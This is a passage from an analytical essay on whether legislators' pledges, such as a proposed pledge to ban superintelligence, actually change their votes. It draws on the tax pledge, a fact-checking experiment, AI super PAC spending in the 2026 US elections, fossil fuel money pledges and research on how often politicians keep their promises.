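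The comparison is also a weak test of the pledge because signers promise only to oppose tax increases. A vote for a tax cut shows their preference but doesn't test that promise. A better study would look at votes to raise taxes and compare Republicans who had signed with the few who had not, or the same legislators before and after signing. Gale and Kelly did neither, because they were asking whether signers were fiscally responsible. Their figures cannot separate the pledge's effect from the signers' convictions.

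Signers could keep their promise on taxes and still vote against the pledge's purpose, which was to make the government spend less by leaving it short of revenue. Of the signers who voted on the Medicare drug benefit of 2003, a huge permanent increase in spending, 86% supported it, compared with about one in five other members. Between 2000 and 2004, federal revenue fell by 3.5% of GDP, adjusted for the business cycle, while spending rose by 1.4%.

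A pledge on superintelligence could fail in a similar way. A legislator might keep a promise to vote for a ban but also vote for subsidies that help companies build the data centres and chips they would need to break the ban.

The Brookings article, written two decades later, objects to the pledge even when signers keep it, because if one party refuses to consider higher taxes, the other has little reason to negotiate over spending. Supporters of an AI ban could answer that they want to rule out some compromises, since they believe one that allowed superintelligence would be a disaster. The objection is stronger against a pledge to reject every bill weaker than a ban, which might lead signers to vote down useful safety rules.

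### Warning legislators that someone is watching

Comparisons between signers and non-signers are hard to interpret because legislators choose whether to sign. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators come under pressure. Nyhan and Reifler (2014) did this in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, with 1,169 state legislators in nine American states before the November 2012 election. All nine states had a local branch of PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation that rates politicians' claims from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

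A third of the legislators received three letters between August and October. The letters reminded them that PolitiFact was active in their state, described how a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election, and included two examples of "Pants on Fire" ratings. Another third received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, to test whether knowing they were being studied was enough to make legislators behave better. The rest received nothing.

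Nyhan and Reifler then counted legislators whose claims PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse, or whose accuracy someone had questioned in the media. These were 1.3% of the legislators who got the warning and 2.8% of the rest. Legislators who knew only about the study did no better than those who received nothing, so the threat of exposure seems to explain the difference. The warned legislators did not get less press coverage, which suggests that they had not just spoken less in public, although they may have made fewer checkable claims.

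The effect is proportionally large but is based on very few people. Five warned legislators were publicly criticised. If they had been criticised at the same rate as the other legislators, the number would have been about 11. The result is statistically significant by the usual standard only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction. It would narrowly miss that standard in a test for a change in either direction. The researchers measured public criticism, not every false statement, and did not study votes or pledges.

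Even so, the experiment is encouraging for campaigners with little money. The researchers only sent letters about an existing fact-checker, and legislators seem to have become more careful. But 21% of the warned legislators returned an enclosed postcard, compared with 34% of those who got the neutral letter, so the warning may also have annoyed its recipients. A group like ControlAI, which relies on legislators' goodwill to get meetings, would have to consider that risk.

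ControlAI could try something similar before a vote on Alex Sobel's bill. It might write to the MPs who had promised to support the bill, telling them which local newspapers would receive the voting record and how it would describe a vote against. Sending the letters to a random half of these MPs would also let it test whether the letters worked. The effect might well be smaller, because keeping a promise to defy the whip is much harder than checking a statistic before using it.

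### AI money in the 2026 midterms

A letter about exposure frightens a legislator more if somebody is ready to pay for advertisements. Several US groups now have the money to do this over AI. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million for or against candidates by 6 November 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker, which put the total for the election cycle at $79 million across 68 seats.

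Groups that want stronger safeguards or oppose the industry's political influence spent $44.4 million, according to Gage, more than the $27.9 million spent by groups that favour light regulation. These figures cover only reported spending on particular candidates, not general advertising about AI. Leading the Future, the main industry network, said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

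| Network | Money or leadership | Aim | General-election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic gave $40 million to its non-profit affiliate | Binding rules for the most advanced developers | Its leading Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
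| Tomorrow Together | Led by Democratic strategists | Make the industry's money a liability | All six of its targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees and teachers' and professors' unions | Make the industry's money a liability | All five of its general-election targets lost |

The two largest networks fought hardest over a House seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the state legislator behind the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary in June. According to Stan, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also made AI safety part of his campaign. According to Rogelberg (2026), Lasher said on election night that he had "some news for the two big AI companies" behind the spending, and his message was unfriendly to both.

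The campaign against Bores was an attempt to deter other legislators from regulating AI by showing that one who did could lose. But an article by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the plan had backfired. Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, republished the article. Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not, and Ball thought Lasher could prove worse for the industry. Leading the Future's statement on the result did not mention Bores. Legislators elsewhere could still have learned that regulating AI can bring $8 million of hostile advertising, regardless of who wins.

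At least one politician, the Republican Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia, did not seem frightened of the AI industry's super PACs. He had resisted White House pressure to drop a bill on AI transparency. He attacked the super PACs during his campaign for the state senate, won, and promised to keep working on AI policy, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

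Voters may not realise that an advertisement has anything to do with AI. Before the Texas primary in March, a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination. Spending can therefore help or hurt a candidate without persuading voters about AI. Norquist's method, by contrast, directly accuses candidates of breaking the tax pledge.

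Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive seat. It spent $4.8 million, according to press reports, supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost in November to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Candidates the network supported also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. But in Florida's 25th District, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it supported, defeated a Republican supported by Public First.

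Public First's successful candidates included Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado. Of the five Republicans whose results Gage lists, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. That is discouraging for anyone who hoped to build a Republican bloc for AI safety through campaign spending.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance appear to have the most impressive record, since all 11 of their general-election targets lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten politicians. Nine were Republicans, and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Gage warns that the effect of the spending is hard to separate from the national swing. The swing does not explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but one race is very little evidence.

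The issue may have mattered more than the money. In July, Axios had found no candidate clearly winning or losing on AI alone, but in an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. If the poll is right, breaking a promise on AI could now hurt an American politician more than the campaigners' small numbers of active supporters would suggest. But the question combined AI with data centres, which voters had just rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters worried about their electricity bills may not care whether their representative kept a promise about superintelligence.

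### Who could enforce an AI pledge

No group attacked a politician for breaking an AI pledge in any of the races that Gage and Stan describe. Public First spent mainly to help allies. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked politicians they regarded as too close to the industry. Leading the Future attacked Bores for something he had done openly and was proud of. Groups have also had little to punish so far, because hardly any of politicians' commitments on AI have come to a vote.

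A group will find it harder to attack a pledge-breaker than an opponent, because a signer who breaks a promise on one bill may still be more sympathetic to its cause than whoever would take the seat. In a safely Republican district, Norquist's allies can avoid this problem by supporting another Republican in the primary, which doesn't put the seat at risk. Guardrails Alliance's campaign against Gomez shows that an AI group will sometimes oppose a Democrat, and it could do the same to a Democrat who had broken the AI Pact. It would have to actually do so, because signers will soon notice if it only attacks Republicans.

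None of these networks is an obvious enforcer for a pledge to ban superintelligence. Public First is the best equipped, with committees for each party and a questionnaire for candidates. But much of its money comes from Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI systems and which a ban would restrict. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic's first donation, of $20 million, went to a group opposed to federal efforts to freeze state regulation without adequate national safeguards. According to a report republished by Rep. Lieu's office, Public First and Leading the Future agree on some safeguards, such as protecting children online, and differ most over whether federal law should override state law. Gage describes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together as objecting more to who controls AI than to the technology.

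ControlAI and PauseAI do care about superintelligence, but they don't have comparable money to spend on elections. In Britain, where ControlAI has most of its signatories, the law strictly limits what outside groups may spend for or against a candidate. Campaigners there would have to rely on publicity and local supporters to enforce pledges.

Publicity requires a record of who promised what and how they voted. The existing AI trackers cover political spending instead. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, runs AI Money Watch, which shows the candidates Leading the Future is supporting or opposing, according to Common Dreams. Transformer, a publication about AI, sorts super PAC spending into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". A third tracker, by the writer Molly White, covers the technology industry's political spending more widely. Voters can use these trackers to see who paid for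 an advertisement, but not whether a signer of the AI Pact went on to support mandatory safety reviews.

A database of promises and votes would be much cheaper than the fight over Bores. Americans for Tax Reform spent about $3.6 million on all its work in 2024, less than half of what Leading the Future spent against him. It would be harder to agree on who decides whether a vote broke a pledge. Signers would want someone who understood the bills, and campaigners would want someone willing to rule against a friend.

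## Pledges to refuse an industry's money

Some campaigns ask politicians to refuse an industry's money instead of promising how they will vote, because a refusal is easier to check. Anyone can look up whether an American politician took a donation, but deciding whether a vote broke a promise takes judgement. The campaigns hope that legislators who owe an industry nothing will be freer to vote against it.

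### The No Fossil Fuel Money pledge

The best-known pledge of this kind is to refuse oil, gas and coal money. It had a forerunner in 2015, when The Nation magazine and the climate group 350 Action asked candidates to "neither solicit nor accept campaign contributions from any oil, gas, or coal company", according to Common Dreams' *Fossil Fuel Funding Boycott Puts Spotlight on Clinton Campaign* (2015). Oil Change Action and Climate Hawks Vote launched the current pledge in 2017. Its organisers recall in the No Fossil Fuel Money Coalition's *History of the Pledge* that they carried it around a California Democratic Party convention on a foam board and dared candidates to sign or explain themselves to 300 activists. About 900 candidates had signed by August 2018, and the coalition counted more than 5,400 signers going into the 2026 elections.

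American companies may not give money directly to federal candidates. Their money reaches candidates through donations from individuals and through political action committees (PACs), which, unlike super PACs, may give to candidates, but only in limited amounts. The No Fossil Fuel Money Coalition's *The No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge* commits signers to refuse any contribution over $200 from a fossil fuel company's PAC, registered lobbyists, board members or top executives. The top executives are those a company must name in its annual filings to the financial regulator, usually the chief executive, the finance chief and the next three highest-paid executives. Signers may still take money from ordinary workers and from union PACs.

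The coalition also defines which companies count as fossil fuel companies. An electricity utility counts if it gets more than half its power or revenue from fossil fuels, or if it helps pay for new gas pipelines or terminals. Petrol stations don't count, because most of their profits come from other goods. The pledge applies from the day a politician signs it and, in the coalition's view, for life.

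The Democratic Party made a similar pledge, but it lasted only two months. In June 2018 the executive committee of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's national organisation, voted unanimously to stop taking money from fossil fuel companies' PACs. On 10 August it voted 30 to 2 to welcome donations from energy workers and their "employers' political action committees". Members had four hours to read the new resolution, according to Sierra Club's *When Fossil Fuel Money Talks, the DNC Listens*. Christine Pelosi, who had sponsored the ban, tried to remove the reference to employers and lost by 28 votes to 4.

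Tom Perez, the DNC's chair, said that some in organised labour saw the ban as an attack on working people. The Intercept's *DNC Pretends Respect for Workers Requires It to Take Corporate PAC Money* (2018) pointed out that the ban had never applied to workers or union PACs, although a separate measure would have capped donations from the industry's employees at $200. A DNC spokesperson denied that the party had reversed its policy and said it had taken no money from the industry's PACs since June.

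The DNC could undo its promise in one conference call, but the 900 or so candidates who had made their own pledges would still be bound by them. A party that tried to refuse AI money might face the same objection from the unions that support data centres.

### Checking the donations

The $200 threshold makes the pledge easier to check because federal candidates must publicly report the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives more than that in an election cycle. A checker can search these reports for fossil fuel companies, then compare donors' names with the companies' filings and lobbyist registers.

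Friends of the Earth Action's *No Fossil Fuel Money Coalition Members Call Out Biden's Questionable Fundraising Practices*, for example, lists nine donations, worth $9,850 in total, that people at energy firms made to Joe Biden's presidential campaign in the two months before he signed the pledge in June 2019. None of them broke the pledge, which doesn't cover earlier donations. The list gives the donors' employers but not their jobs, so a reader would still have to find out which donors were executives.

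The coalition has too many signers to check them all, so it waits for someone to report a suspicious donation. If it confirms a breach, it gives the politician a week to return the money or give the same amount to a climate justice group. The coalition removes politicians who do neither from its list of signers and names them publicly.

The No Fossil Fuel Money Coalition's *Who's broken the pledge?* lists 23 politicians, less than 0.5% of signers. The true rate of violations is probably higher, since the coalition depends on tips. Eight are listed for taking money from a single utility, Dominion Energy. A few are listed for reasons other than taking a forbidden donation. The coalition accuses one of making sure that the California Democratic Party could take oil money, and another of denying having signed despite photographs of the signing.

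Beto O'Rourke, a Texas Democrat, appears on the list after signing twice. He first signed during his 2018 US Senate campaign, but the coalition removed him after reports that he had taken money from executives. His campaign seems to have thought the pledge covered only PACs, according to The Texas Tribune's *Beto O'Rourke signs "No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge" after weeks of pressure* (2019). Common Dreams (2019) reported that he returned executives' donations and signed again as a presidential candidate. The coalition says he took fossil fuel money again when he ran for governor.

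The 2019 wording may have contributed to the first breach, because it mentioned only contributions "from the oil, gas, and coal industry". The current text names executives, lobbyists and PACs, and gives the threshold.

Biden's campaign raised the question of who counts as a fossil fuel executive. On 5 September 2019 he was due at a New York fundraiser co-hosted by Andrew Goldman, a co-founder of the natural gas company Western LNG. At a televised climate forum the night before, Biden denied that Goldman was a fossil fuel executive, then said he would refuse Goldman's help if Goldman turned out to have responsibilities at the company. According to The Intercept's *After Climate Forum, Biden Heads to a Fundraiser Co-Hosted by a Fossil* (2019), journalists then found a 2018 filing in which Western had named Goldman when asked about its senior management. The company's website also listed him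 second under "leadership".

Biden attended anyway. The Washington Times (2019) reported that he told the guests he would not take money from the industry's executives and was not doing so that evening. One of his advisers wrote that he had not violated the pledge, according to The Hill's *Biden defends ties to former fossil fuel executive at climate forum* (2019).

Members of the coalition later agreed that there had been no "technical violation", because the people involved were not named executives or registered lobbyists. They still thought Biden had acted against the spirit of the pledge, which ends by committing signers to put health, climate and democracy ahead of the industry's profits. The definition was precise enough for both sides to agree on whether he had broken the rules. But it allowed a valuable form of help, since the host of a fundraiser can bring in far more than one person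 may legally donate. An AI pledge with the same definition would also miss executives of private companies, which generally don't have to publish filings that name their executives.

Money can also reach signers through their colleagues. In 2018, End Citizens United, a group that campaigns against big money in politics, started a broader pledge to refuse all corporate PAC money. Many Democrats who signed the pledge accept donations from leadership PACs, which members of Congress set up to support other candidates. These PACs often take corporate money. Kalra (2026), in *How corporate PAC money gets to Democrats who swore it off*, found that nearly half of the money Cait Conley, a New York candidate, had received from federal PACs came from committees that took corporate PAC money.

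End Citizens United says that this does not break its pledge. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a non-profit that studies money in politics, told Kalra that a company gets less access to lawmakers when its money goes through a leadership PAC. That is a fair defence if the pledge is meant to break personal ties between companies and politicians, but it is less convincing to voters who thought the candidate was running without corporate money.

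### Did refusing the money change votes?

No study appears to have compared signers' climate votes before and after they took the fossil fuel pledge. When Jenkins wrote about candidates refusing corporate PAC money in *Rejecting Pacs and Expecting Small-Dollars*, researchers had not yet examined even whether candidates kept those pledges. The effect on votes is probably small, judging by indirect evidence from studies of donations and votes.

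One reason is that companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment* (Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues, 2020) used 28 years of donation records and found that legislators who voted against environmental policies later received more money from the industry. Sierra Club reported in 2018 that almost 90% of the oil and gas industry's contributions went to Republicans. The pledge spread mainly among Democrats, so many signers were refusing money they were unlikely to be offered.

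The same is true of corporate money in general. A Democratic operative told Kalra that few corporate PACs want to give to a Democrat who is challenging a Republican or running for an open seat, so refusing "should be an easy choice". A researcher at the transparency group OpenSecrets told WhoWhatWhy that famous politicians can also refuse easily because individual supporters give them millions. Refusing money is the strongest commitment on the ladder only for politicians who would otherwise have received some.

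Donations seem to have some influence on votes. Gao and Huang (2023), in *Corporate Capture of Congress in Carbon Politics*, examined 37,443 votes by individual politicians on 126 closely contested climate bills from 2011 to 2021. They scored each politician's dependence on carbon from the emissions of the companies that donated to them, weighted by how much each gave. When this score was one standard deviation higher, a politician was 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to vote against climate action.

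To test whether the money changed votes, Gao and Huang looked at members of Congress who narrowly lost their seats. Their donors had to find other politicians to support, so some colleagues received more carbon money for reasons unrelated to their votes. Those colleagues became about one percentage point more likely to vote against climate action for each standard deviation of exposure to the redirected money.

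If this result applies to signers, one who gave up substantial carbon money might cast one or two more votes for climate action in every hundred. That could matter on a very close bill if many legislators did the same. But Democrats in the study voted against climate action only 3.0% of the time, compared with 93.2% for Republicans, so most signers had little room to improve.

The coalition also says that in hundreds of elections, signers have beaten incumbents who had not signed. Replacing a legislator would change far more votes than persuading one to refuse donations. However, the pledge may have had little to do with these results, because challengers find it easiest to sign and the coalition does not compare these races with similar ones in which nobody signed.

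### Spending that a candidate cannot refuse

Candidates can return a donation, but when a super PAC buys an advertisement without consulting them, they can only say publicly that the help is unwelcome. In late 2019 Biden dropped his opposition to super PAC support, and coalition members conceded that the pledge did not cover such support.

Even a candidate's sincere rejection of a group's support may not stop the advertisements. The American Prospect (2026) reports that Denise Powell, a candidate for Congress in Nebraska, rejected the support of Democratic Majority for Israel, which then transferred its advertising to another organisation.

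Some candidates have tried to solve this problem with the People's Pledge, an agreement between opponents to discourage outside advertising. If a registered PAC pays for an ad that helps a candidate, the candidate gives half the ad's cost to charity from campaign funds, or 75% if the group hides its donors. This gives super PACs a reason not to advertise for candidates they support. Elizabeth Warren and Scott Brown signed the pledge in their 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, and The American Prospect reports that outside advertising fell significantly.

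The agreement depends on opponents signing it too. In March 2026 Brad Lander challenged Dan Goldman, a New York congressman, to sign it with him. Goldman instead offered to denounce super PAC spending and stop negative messages, without putting any campaign money at risk. Yet Goldman has signed the fossil fuel pledge, according to the No Fossil Fuel Money Coalition's *Congressional Signers*.

The People's Pledge works best with two candidates, because an attack on one clearly helps the other. In the crowded Manhattan primary where Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, it would have been hard to decide which of his opponents should pay. A hostile group could also buy advertisements praising a candidate to drain the campaign's funds.

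Democrats are having the same argument about the next presidential race. In August 2025 the DNC resolved to remove unlimited corporate and undisclosed money from its 2028 primaries. Rahm Emanuel and others have since questioned whether candidates can safely denounce super PACs that can still spend against them, according to *Democrats Worried DNC's Super PAC Pledge Could Leave Candidates Defenseless* (Chastain, 2026).

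### Disavowing Leading the Future

Campaigners against the AI industry's money have mostly asked for disavowals, because the industry's super PACs spend independently of candidates. On 15 April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups, including child safety and AI safety organisations, asked Democratic members of Congress to reject the endorsement of Leading the Future, a super PAC network. The Tech Oversight Project's *Coalition Letter* (2026) named five members, among them Jimmy Gomez, who lost his seat in November. It criticised the network's links to Donald Trump and its opposition to state laws that protect children and workers. The published excerpts do not mention superintelligence, and a member could have met every request in them without taking a position on any bill.

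Leading the Future endorsed Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon and two other Democrats, all of whom had said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop*. When Transformer asked Hoyle about the endorsement in May, she called for regulation to stop AI from hurting workers and the public. A spokesperson added that she had not sought the endorsement or known about it in advance.

Transformer then asked Leading the Future for comment, and Hoyle's office soon sent a new statement and revised it several times. In the last version, Hoyle said the network had endorsed her because it was building "a broader coalition around AI regulation", and that she could not ignore the industry. The spokesperson also disclosed that Hoyle had filled in a questionnaire from a group funded by Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*.

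The spokesperson said there were "no finances to necessarily reject here", but Think Big, a super PAC that Leading the Future funds, had reported spending $292,419 on advertisements supporting Hoyle. Her staff may not have known that Think Big was connected to Leading the Future. Under the People's Pledge, her campaign would have had to give at least $146,000 to charity because of those advertisements, so her staff would have had a strong reason to find out. Hoyle was the clear favourite in her primary, so the episode also suggests that even a fairly safe politician may not want to offend a rich supporter.

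AI Money Watch, a website Demand Progress launched in June, makes such connections easier for voters to find. It takes Leading the Future's spending from federal filings and flags the candidates that group endorses, according to Demand Progress' *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026). At its launch the site covered 21 races and 13 endorsed candidates, and the three biggest beneficiaries were all Democrats, Common Dreams reported. To help enforce a pledge, the site would also need to record whether each candidate had disavowed the help and later retracted the disavowal.

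Some candidates rejected AI money without signing a pledge. Paul Kendrick, running for the Illinois House, told the Chicago Tribune that he did not want support from a PAC funded by Meta. Jack Schlossberg, one of Bores's opponents, advertised that he took no AI PAC money, although an OpenAI investor who helps fund a Leading the Future affiliate had donated to his campaign. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, AI super PACs were changing their tactics in response to a backlash in both parties.

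### Which AI money to refuse

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wrote in March 2026 that politicians, especially Democrats, "should pledge not to take AI money", according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal for AI data* (2026). She did not define "AI money", which could include money from Leading the Future or the technology companies' own PACs, donations from AI engineers, or Anthropic's money for groups that want stricter rules.

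No Big Tech Money, an older pledge that began in 2023, avoids this vagueness by naming companies. Its signers refuse contributions over $200 from the PACs, named executives and lobbyists of Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Its rules for breaches are almost the same as the fossil fuel pledge's. But its list of companies omits OpenAI and Anthropic, so a signer could take a large donation from the head of either.

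Some Republicans had sworn off money from a similar list of five companies. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, an industry group that represents Amazon and Google, argued in the group's *Why Republicans are swearing off taking Big Tech money* that refusing their money would leave only their competitors with influence. NetChoice has an interest in the matter, but the point applies well to AI, where competitors fund opposing sides.

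The pledge that QuitGPT promotes asks politicians to reject only one network, Leading the Future. Its supporters include End Citizens United and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group that helped spread the fossil fuel pledge. Signers can still accept help from Public First, the network that Anthropic backs. They can also use the same defence as Hoyle's office, because Leading the Future often spends through affiliates with other names. The pledge should therefore cover any group that the network funds.

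A signer who accepts Public First's help may still look inconsistent. Opponents criticised Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Scott Wiener in California over support from Public First, even though the group wants more regulation. Its non-profit arm does not have to disclose its donors, the Texas Tribune notes, so a candidate may not know which companies or executives funded an advertisement.

Refusing all AI companies' money would be more consistent, and outsiders could check direct donations. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes a database that already tracks donations from employees of the major AI companies. But if signers rejected help from every AI super PAC, the friendly groups would be the most likely to respect their wishes. Public First might withdraw from a race if an ally asked, while Leading the Future would have no reason to stop attacking a candidate it wanted to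 defeat.

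## How often pledges elsewhere became votes and laws

Refusing an industry's money doesn't commit a politician to any policy, and a campaign that wants a law needs votes. People tend to doubt that politicians act on their policy promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey of 33 countries that asked whether MPs try to keep their election promises. In 31 of the countries, more people disagreed than agreed.

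### Promises by parties

Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) studied over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that many parties were highly likely to keep their pledges once in government. For the 2016 version of the study, which covered 18,743 pledges, the researchers read manifestos and picked out statements that committed the party to something checkable. They counted "we support" as a pledge if the policy was specific, but did not count "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families". They then checked laws, decrees and budgets to judge whether the party had kept each pledge fully, partly or not at all. When seven researchers independently judged the same 40 pledges, pairs agreed 93% of the time on average.

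Governing parties at least partly kept 59% of their pledges overall and 86% in Britain. All five British governments in the data were single-party majorities, so they had no partners to bargain with. After adjusting for how long the government lasted and other factors, the odds of keeping a pledge were about a third as high for a party in a majority coalition as for one governing alone with a majority. If a party governing alone had an 86% chance of keeping a particular pledge, a party in such a coalition would have about a 68% chance. Coalition parties were more likely to keep a pledge if they held the prime ministership or if a partner had made a similar one. Controlling the relevant ministry made no clear difference.

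These rates are for parties that won power, so they are a poor guide to what a list of backbenchers can deliver. Backbenchers are closer to an opposition party, since they control neither the budget nor most of the parliamentary timetable. Thomson and colleagues found that British opposition parties saw fewer of their pledges carried out than governing parties did. The opposition rate was higher in some countries, such as Germany (45%), but governments there were often doing things they had also promised or that nobody opposed. An AI campaign would probably gain more from one clear sentence in the manifesto of a party about to govern alone than from dozens of signatures by its backbenchers.

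Promises to preserve an existing policy are also easier to keep. Governing parties kept 89% of their 755 promises of this kind, which implies that they kept about 56% of their promises to change something. A promise to ban superintelligence is one of the harder ones because a ban would need a new law, even though its supporters want to stop something from happening. It would be easier to keep a promise to vote against any bill that overrides state AI laws.

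Globalisation makes promises of change even harder to keep. Thomson and Schneider (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept?*, examined thousands of promises in 12 democracies over more than four decades and found that governing parties kept a smaller share where the economy was more open to the world. International law limits what a government may do, companies can threaten to move, and economic shocks can hit before the government acts on a promise. For example, the British Conservatives repeatedly promised to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands", but European Union rules on free movement and employers' demand for workers hindered them, and net migration was above 330,000 by 2015.

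If a government tried to ban superintelligence on its own, AI companies would threaten to move their laboratories abroad, and voters may not accept that as an excuse for breaking a pledge. In an American survey experiment by Thomson and Schneider, respondents punished a politician for breaking a promise even when told that international constraints had made it hard to keep. They were less forgiving than respondents in the foreign-crisis experiments, where new information removed almost all of the punishment. Thomson and Schneider think this is because voters expect politicians to consider such constraints before promising. They also found that breaking a vague promise loses fewer votes than breaking a precise one, which gives legislators another reason to prefer vague wording.

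### Promises by individual legislators

Politicians sign AI pledges as individuals, so studies of individual legislators are more relevant. Before the 1996 election, candidates for the US Congress answered a questionnaire about their positions called the National Political Awareness Test. Ringquist and Dasse (2004), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Campaign Promises?*, compared the winners' answers on the environment with their votes over the next two years. Members voted as they had said they would 73% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because voting at random would have matched their answers about 50% of the time.

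Members' answers to the questionnaire helped to predict their votes even after the researchers accounted for party, campaign contributions and previous environmental record, so voters could learn something new from it. But the questionnaire may not have changed how any member voted, because an answer could simply reveal an opinion that the member's past votes had not shown.

A later study, *Campaign Promises, Democratic Governance, and Environmental Policy in the U.S. Congress*, describes legislators as routinely defecting from their promises. This is compatible with the earlier, more positive description, since a member who keeps 73% of promises still breaks more than a quarter. The later study also found that legislators were much more likely to break promises to protect the environment than promises on the other side. Party, constituents and the influence of the majority party all affected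 who defected. If promises to regulate AI companies are as likely to be broken as promises to regulate polluters, a campaign should expect its signers to break their promises more often than legislators who promised to oppose regulation do.

Matsusaka (2024) found that when legislators' ideology conflicted with citizens' preferences, they voted with their ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in competitive districts, and those free of term limits, were no more likely to vote as citizens wanted. The study measured agreement with public opinion rather than signed promises, and an opponent can publicize a broken promise more easily than a gap between a vote and an opinion poll. Still, the result suggests that fear of the next election is a weak way to hold signers to a pledge, and that a campaign does better to find legislators who believe in its cause than to put electoral pressure on those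 who don't.

### Cosponsors who vote no

An American legislator who cosponsors a bill has made something close to a promise to vote for it. Bernhard and Sulkin (2013), in *Commitment and Consequences*, looked at every decision to cosponsor in the House of Representatives from 1989 to the start of 2005, and at the members who then voted against bills they had cosponsored. They expected this to be rare, because legislators depend on each other's support and would remember who had let them down. The evidence fitted this expectation, and members who went back on a cosponsorship seemed to have more trouble later getting colleagues to support their own bills.

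This works even if voters notice nothing, because the bill's sponsor knows exactly who backed out and will be asked for favours by the same people next year. British signatories to ControlAI's statement have no such obligation to a particular colleague, because nobody in Parliament was counting on their signatures. Adding a name to Alex Sobel's bill creates something closer to that obligation, since Sobel would know who had withdrawn their support.

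Legislators who cosponsor a bill may still vote against it if party leaders change it. In May 2014 the House passed the USA Freedom Act, which was meant to restrict the government's bulk collection of phone records, by 303 votes to 121. *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures* (Kirkland and Harden, 2016) reports that half of the bill's 152 cosponsors voted against it. House leaders had weakened the bill before the vote, and several of its original supporters thought it no longer did what they had signed up for. A simple count would treat the cosponsors who voted no as promise breakers, though some of them were being more faithful to the original bill than those who voted yes.

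Other reversals are harder to defend. In 2010 six Republican senators voted against creating a commission on the national debt that they had cosponsored, after their leader, Mitch McConnell, came out against it. Kirkland and Harden tested whether this was typical, using votes in the US House and 46 state lower chambers. Reversals were rare overall, and most likely when a legislator's constituents and party leaders wanted different things. In the states, this pattern was stronger in the majority party, especially where it tightly controlled the agenda.

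That is bad for a campaign like ControlAI's, whose MP signatories sit mainly on the government side. Labour backbenchers have the votes to pass a bill, but they are also the MPs whose minds party leaders have the most reason and opportunity to change.

### Separating the pledge from the person

None of the studies so far shows how a legislator would have voted without making the promise. The difficulty is the selection effect, and a small piece of arithmetic makes it clear:

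gap between signers' and non-signers' votes = effect of signing on the signers + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose 90% of signers vote for a ban and only 30% of non-signers do. If 85% of the signers would have voted for the ban without signing, the pledge accounts for 5 of the 60 percentage points between the two groups. The other 55 are there because politicians who already supported the ban were more likely to sign. A campaign that advertised the whole gap as proof that pledges work would be overstating their effect.

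Ringquist and Dasse adjusted for party and past votes, which removes part of the problem but not differences that nobody recorded, such as how strongly a legislator feels. The timing of signatures can help a little. Early signers of the debt-limit pledge in *Tea and Sympathy* kept it and some later signers broke it, which is roughly what one would expect if conviction mattered and the signature did not. A better method is to follow the same legislators before and after they sign and compare them with similar colleagues who never sign. Even then, a legislator may sign because they have just changed their mind, and the comparison would count a vote they would have cast anyway as an effect of the pledge.

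The cleanest way to test whether pledges change votes is to randomize who is asked to sign. A campaign could brief every legislator in the same way, ask a random half to sign, and then compare how the two halves voted. It would have to count those who refused as part of the asked group. Dropping them would reintroduce selection bias, because the campaign would be comparing willing signers with a mix of willing and unwilling legislators.

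Britain has too few legislators for such a lottery. If ControlAI had run one with the 160 or so legislators it met, half of those asked had signed, and signing had made each signer 10 points more likely to vote for a ban, support would be 5 points higher among those asked than among the rest. But if about 30% of legislators would have supported the ban anyway, groups of 80 would often differ by 7 points through luck alone. To have a four in five chance of detecting the effect, the campaign would need roughly 2,700 legislators, more than four times the membership of the House of Commons. The American states, with over 7,000 legislators between them, are about the only place with enough.

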